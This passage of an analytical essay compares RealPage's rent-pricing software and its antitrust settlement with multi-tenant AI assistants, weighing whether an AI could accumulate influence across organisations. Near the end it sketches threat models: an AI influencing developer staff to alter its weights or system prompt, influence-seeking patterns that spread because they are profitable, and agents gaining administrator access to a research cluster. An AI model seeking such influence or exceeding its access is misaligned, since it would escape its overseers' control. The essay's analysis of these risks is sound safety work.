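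The conclusion about average prices depends on the assumptions. In a draft titled *Third Party Pricing Algorithm and the Intensity of Competition*, Harrington (2020) found higher average prices even when only one firm used the software. Average prices also rise in models where the supplier and its clients collude. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) derives a test for collusion. As more competitors subscribe, subscribers' average prices should rise if there is an agreement and stay about the same if there is none.

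### How much the software raised rents

Calder-Wang and Kim studied rents in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with pricing software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more of their flats. In the recovery they charged more and had more empty flats. Software that adjusts quickly to demand could produce this pattern without any coordination.

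Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using a given program charged higher rents and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where more of their competitors used the same program. This looks like an agreement by Harrington's test, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern. They therefore built a model of how renters choose homes and tested whether landlords' prices fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profit or with landlords maximising their joint profit. Joint maximisation fitted better among landlords using the same program. They stress that this is not proof of collusion, and they had no access to the software.

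Estimates of the cost to renters differ. Calder-Wang and Kim's paper gives an average of 25 dollars a month on 4.2 million homes, but their slides for a conference later the same month give 53 dollars. These figures are 1.7% and 3.7% of the average rent in their ten-city sample, which is 1,431 dollars. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at 70 dollars, or 4%, but its method assumed that the software coordinated rents.

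A PYMNTS article argues that the effect in Calder-Wang and Kim's paper is small because landlords in the rental market have less to gain from coordination. A landlord with an empty flat can let it later, perhaps at a higher rent, so landlords have a reason to hold some flats back even without coordinating.

Pooled information could also change rents without any collusion, because landlords who know more about the market may independently choose different prices. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate the two effects (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026). Until someone can separate them, nobody can tell from the rent figures how much of the change came from sharing data and how much from sharing a supplier.

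### What the Justice Department restricted

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and agreed a settlement in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of RealPage's programs used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The data included rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and some of it flowed automatically from landlords' building-management software. The statement also alleges that special rules in the programs tended to push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings.

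Under the settlement, the software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information at runtime, when it calculates a rent for a particular building. To train the models behind the software, RealPage may use other landlords' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.

For an AI provider, runtime data corresponds to whatever an instance has in its context, and a trained pricing model corresponds to $\theta$. The Justice Department limited both, so it evidently thought that keeping competitors' records apart at runtime was not enough if a model could learn from all of them beforehand. Beyond data, it also required that landlords be free to override a recommended rent, and that any cap on how fast rents can change apply equally to increases and decreases.

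Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group, called the settlement a sham. He told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Harrington's model partly supports him. In it, a supplier can hurt renters through its design alone, although the average rent does not rise.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a judge had approved the settlement, which contains no admission of wrongdoing. According to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, 41 property companies have agreed to pay renters about $360 million while denying they broke the law, and the renters' case against RealPage continues.

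The comparison with AI assistants has an important weakness, which is that RealPage's managers chose what its software would maximise. The firm profits when landlords find the software worth paying for, and landlords bought it to earn more. The case is evidence that a company can influence a market through a tool that many organisations use, but not that the tool could develop an aim of its own and pursue it across them. Rents are also unusually easy to coordinate, since each recommendation is a single number that the supplier can compare with what the landlord later charged. An assistant that helps one firm with hiring and another with contracts has no such simple measure of whether its advice worked.

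### A few powerful organisations, or many rivals

Someone who accepts that tenants are separate might still defend step 5 by replying that a few large organisations would be enough. How much of a society a pool covers depends on how unevenly people are divided among organisations. If organisation $j$ has a share $s_j$ of all the people, the chance that two people picked at random belong to the same one is

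$$H = \sum_j s_j^2.$$

Economists use the same sum to measure concentration in a market. If a million people are split equally among 1,000 companies, $H$ is 0.1%, so nearly all the pairs that a go-between might exploit cross a tenant boundary. If one organisation had 30% of the people and the rest stayed in companies of 1,000, $H$ would be about 9%.

Counting employees understates the influence of some organisations. A tax authority can affect everyone in a country, including people who have never used an assistant. If officials came to rely on one assistant for briefings and draft rules, influence over a few thousand of them could matter more than influence over a million shoppers. Officials would still have to approve the rules, and courts, legislators and journalists would examine the results. These checks would give less protection if those people relied on similar summaries instead of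 doing their own reading.

This reply is strongest for AI developers. An AI that gained influence over a developer's staff or systems might alter the weights or the system prompt, and every tenant would receive the change through the ordinary update. Neither tenant separation nor per-user memory would stop it. This isn't purely hypothetical, since agents have gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though they were trying to pass a test. The reply is much weaker for an ordinary large company. Its assistant might gain great influence over the staff but would have to reach the public through the company's products, where competitors and customers can respond.

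The opposite reply is that rivalry keeps influence divided. If an assistant served its own ends at a company's expense, the company would lose money and could switch to another provider. Departments compete for budgets and have reason to question each other's figures. The rental studies offer some support, because Calder-Wang and Kim found no statistically significant evidence of coordination between users of rival programs. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the groups with the best combinations of business and ethics scores were often those whose agents all had the same kind of instructions, either to ignore ethics or not. A company that used agents with conflicting aims might likewise be harder for an AI to direct.

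Competition between companies is a weaker check on an AI whose pursuit of influence also makes money for the company running it. The influence-seeking patterns Christiano describes spread by being useful, and a company would have no commercial reason to remove one that raised its profits. Competition also does not reduce AI's total influence. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, it drives each firm to hand more decisions to AI, and if rival models give similar advice, choosing between them will change little.

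Rivals can also merge. When RealPage bought its main competitor in December 2017, over 95% of landlords using pricing software became customers of one company. RealPage says the two programs' databases remained separate. Calder-Wang and Kim tested the merged company's clients for full coordination and did not get a statistically significant result, which they consider consistent with the two systems not being fully integrated.
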